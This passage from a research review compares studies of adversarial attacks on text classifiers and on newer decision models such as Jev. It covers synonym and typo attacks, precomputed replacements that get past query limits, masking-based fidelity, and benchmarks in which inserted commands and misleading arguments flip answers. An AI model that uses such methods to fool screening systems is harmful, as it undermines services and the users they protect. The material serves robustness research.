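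Both studies tested a version of DeBERTa on the same collection of film reviews. High-temperature training raised accuracy under TextFooler by 37.9 points in Wang and Lin's test but by only 8 points in Raina and colleagues' test with recalibration. The studies used different versions of DeBERTa and different training temperatures, but much of the larger gain may still not reflect real robustness.

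The advantage of TTSO++ over TTSO is also hard to explain. TTSO++ sets the temperature to 10 + 0.5 · H(p), where H(p) is the entropy of the predicted probabilities. With two labels, the entropy is at most 0.69, so the temperature only ranges from 10 to 10.35, which seems too small a change to consistently improve robustness.

### Familiar attacks and query limits

Training a model on examples of one attack usually helps most against that attack. When Raina and colleagues added examples from the typo attack DeepWordBug to a model's training set, accuracy rose by 17.3 points under DeepWordBug but by only 3.4 to 5.7 points under three attacks that replace words. Testing with DeepWordBug alone would have overstated the defence's benefit against the other attacks at least threefold.

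Limits on queries can be misleading too, because an attacker can prepare in advance. Enhos, Wein and Alfeld (2025), in *Minimizing Queries, Maximizing Impact*, attacked film reviews containing each of 200 common words and recorded which replacements flipped the label. Replacing "brilliant" with "brainy", for instance, was effective at making positive reviews look negative. Their program tries the highest-scoring of these replacements first when it attacks a new review.

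The attack succeeded 99.7% of the time with an average of 27 queries, 30% fewer than the closest competitor. That average excludes the preparation, which the attacker can do on a similar model without the defender seeing it. A website that blocks users after a few hundred queries would stop many ordinary search-based attacks but probably not this one.

### Masking words is a different test

Researchers often test explanations by masking the words that a model seems to rely on. It is tempting to treat the result as a measure of robustness as well, but Crothers, Viktor and Japkowicz (2023), in *Robust Infidelity*, found no simple relationship between the two. They masked each text's words in order of importance until the label changed, then computed

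fidelity = 1 − average share of words masked

A high score means that masking a few words is enough to change the label. Some researchers take this as a sign that the model is interpretable, but it may also mean the model is easy to fool.

On Wikipedia comments labelled toxic or harmless, BERT's fidelity was 30.4% and RoBERTa's was 11.8%, though they classified the comments about equally well. RoBERTa kept its original label throughout the masking on 86% of the comments, compared with 9% for BERT. About 91% of the comments were harmless, and removing words from a harmless comment rarely makes it toxic. RoBERTa's unchanged labels were therefore usually correct, but they lowered its fidelity score.

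Crothers and colleagues also trained 32 models on attacked texts. Adversarial training raised BERT's fidelity on one set of online comments from 10.3% to between 32.1% and 80.5%, depending on the attack used in training. On film reviews, fidelity hardly changed, from 49.1% to between 45.4% and 49.9%. Adversarial training therefore had no consistent effect on sensitivity to masking. Crothers and colleagues report no accuracy under attack for these models, so the experiment does not show how closely that sensitivity tracks robustness.

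Masked texts also differ from anything the model saw in training, which makes its behaviour erratic. In one film review excerpt, masking "beautiful", "images" and "solemn" lowered the probability of a positive label from 99.1% to 71.7%. Masking two more words left only the word "words" and raised the probability to 94.8%.

Replacing a word with a synonym preserves its meaning, while masking the word removes that meaning, so a model can pass one test and fail the other. Chen and Ji's word-deletion tests of VMASK therefore don't show how robust the model is. Masking and an attack can still sometimes expose the same weakness. A model changed its label for a news story about a "recall vote" in Venezuela from world news to business when an attacker replaced "vote" with "election", and also when researchers masked "vote".

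### Two benchmarks of decision models

Two benchmarks from 2026 test decision models, a newer kind of classifier. A decision model receives a text, a question and the possible answers, and returns probabilities or a score instead of written text. Unlike a BERT classifier, it needs no retraining for new labels. The best known is Jev, which the company TypeSafe introduced in September 2026. Web services use these models to screen messages or choose an action, often without human review when the model's confidence is high.

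Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *JevAdvBench*, attacked Jev with 12 methods on 862 questions:

1. **Start from correct answers.** They attacked only questions that Jev answered correctly. When they repeated those questions unchanged, only 0.17% of its answers were wrong.
2. **Search for an edit.** For most methods, another language model proposed edits, received Jev's responses, and tried again.
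3. **Check the label.** Language models reviewed the edits and rejected those that changed the correct answer. Of 7,802 altered questions, 5,586 remained.
4. **Repeat the result.** An attack succeeded only if Jev gave a wrong answer in at least two of three calls.

The table shows how often selected attacks succeeded, in per cent.

| Edit | Before the label check | After |
|---|---|---|
| Replace words with synonyms | 27.5 | 9.1 |
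| Change characters | 41.2 | 24.1 |
| Rephrase a passage | 10.4 | 8.0 |
| Add irrelevant background | 75.9 | 67.4 |
| Add a flawed argument for a wrong answer | 79.6 | 77.2 |
| Add a command to give a wrong answer | 93.1 | 92.0 |

Hu and colleagues conclude that small edits have little effect on the model. On a sample of 465 combinations of question and method, the full search succeeded 43.2% of the time, compared with 13.1% for the first proposal alone. High confidence didn't reliably indicate a correct answer, since 23.5% of the answers that still had a confidence of at least 0.8 under attack were wrong.

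In *DecisionRobust*, Lan, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a higher success rate for text edits. They attacked Jev with eight text-editing programs, including TextFooler, and also altered sensor readings in two of the tasks. At least one attack succeeded on 69.7% of the inputs that Jev had classified correctly. Two other language models then answered the altered questions without seeing the correct answers. The rate fell to 36.6% when the researchers counted only attacks after which both models still gave the original answer.

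### Reconciling the results

The two benchmarks give similar results for synonyms. Lan and colleagues ran TextFooler on 16 groups of tasks, and its median success rate was about 42% before the label check and 5% after it. Hu and colleagues' figure for synonyms was 9.1%, but they leave rejected edits out of the total, while Lan and colleagues count them as failed attacks. If rejected edits were counted as failures, Hu and colleagues' figure would be about 6%.

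Lan and colleagues' overall rate is higher mainly because they count an input as broken if any attack succeeds, and because one of their attacks was especially strong. Charmer, which changes characters, succeeded on 59.2% of the film reviews after the label check, using an average of 5,756 queries per input. TextFooler, which substitutes synonyms, succeeded on 12.2% with an average of 329 queries. Hu and colleagues stopped their character attack at 1,024 queries. So Jev resists ordinary synonym attacks but is vulnerable to a long search for damaging typos.

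Search effort also explains the different results for commands. Lan and colleagues used fixed wording, and a direct command at the end of the text changed 22.2% of Jev's answers. In Hu and colleagues' tests, the first attempt at a command worked about a quarter of the time, but the command in the table worked 92.0% of the time after a search.

The label checks may reject a valid attack if the altered text also fools the models that check it, so the checked success rates could be too low. Hu and colleagues compared their stricter review with case-by-case judgements by another language model, and the two agreed only 74% of the time. The true success rates probably lie between the raw and checked figures.

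### What this means for defences built for BERT

Newer models may already resist synonym attacks better than BERT does with a defence. In Wang and Lin's tests on SST-2, TextFooler flipped 93% of BERT's correct labels, and 53% when BERT was defended with TTSO++. Lan and colleagues report 31% for Jev on reviews from the same collection, before the label check. The tests used different samples and Lan and colleagues took only 50 reviews, but the gap is large. A defence that helps BERT somewhat with synonyms may therefore add little to a newer model.

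The older results need a label check too, but it would be wrong to adjust them by Jev's pass rate. Only about 40% of TextFooler's successes against Jev on film reviews passed the check, while human judges in Xu and colleagues' study of BERT accepted 69% of TextFooler's altered film reviews. The checks differed, but the gap may also arise because a model that is harder to fool leads the attack to try more drastic replacements, which are more likely to change the correct label.

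A model that resists edits doesn't necessarily resist inserted commands. Lan and colleagues tested 30 models on their final set of attacks. The model least affected by edits was wrong on 11.4% of the edited texts, but it gave the attacker's chosen answer to 55.3% of the inserted commands.

Selection is relevant again because inserted arguments can change the predictor's output, and a selector could in principle remove them before the predictor receives the text. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, a customer asks how many disposable virtual cards they can make per day, and Jev has to choose what a direct answer must provide. The correct choice is "limit", but when the attacker adds that the number of cards "depends on your balance", Jev chooses "balance" with at least 0.96 confidence.

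A selector trained to find relevant text would have more trouble dropping this argument than a sentence about tea. It might well keep the argument, which is on topic, uses the same words as the question and appears to bear directly on the answer. Neither benchmark tested word selection as a defence.
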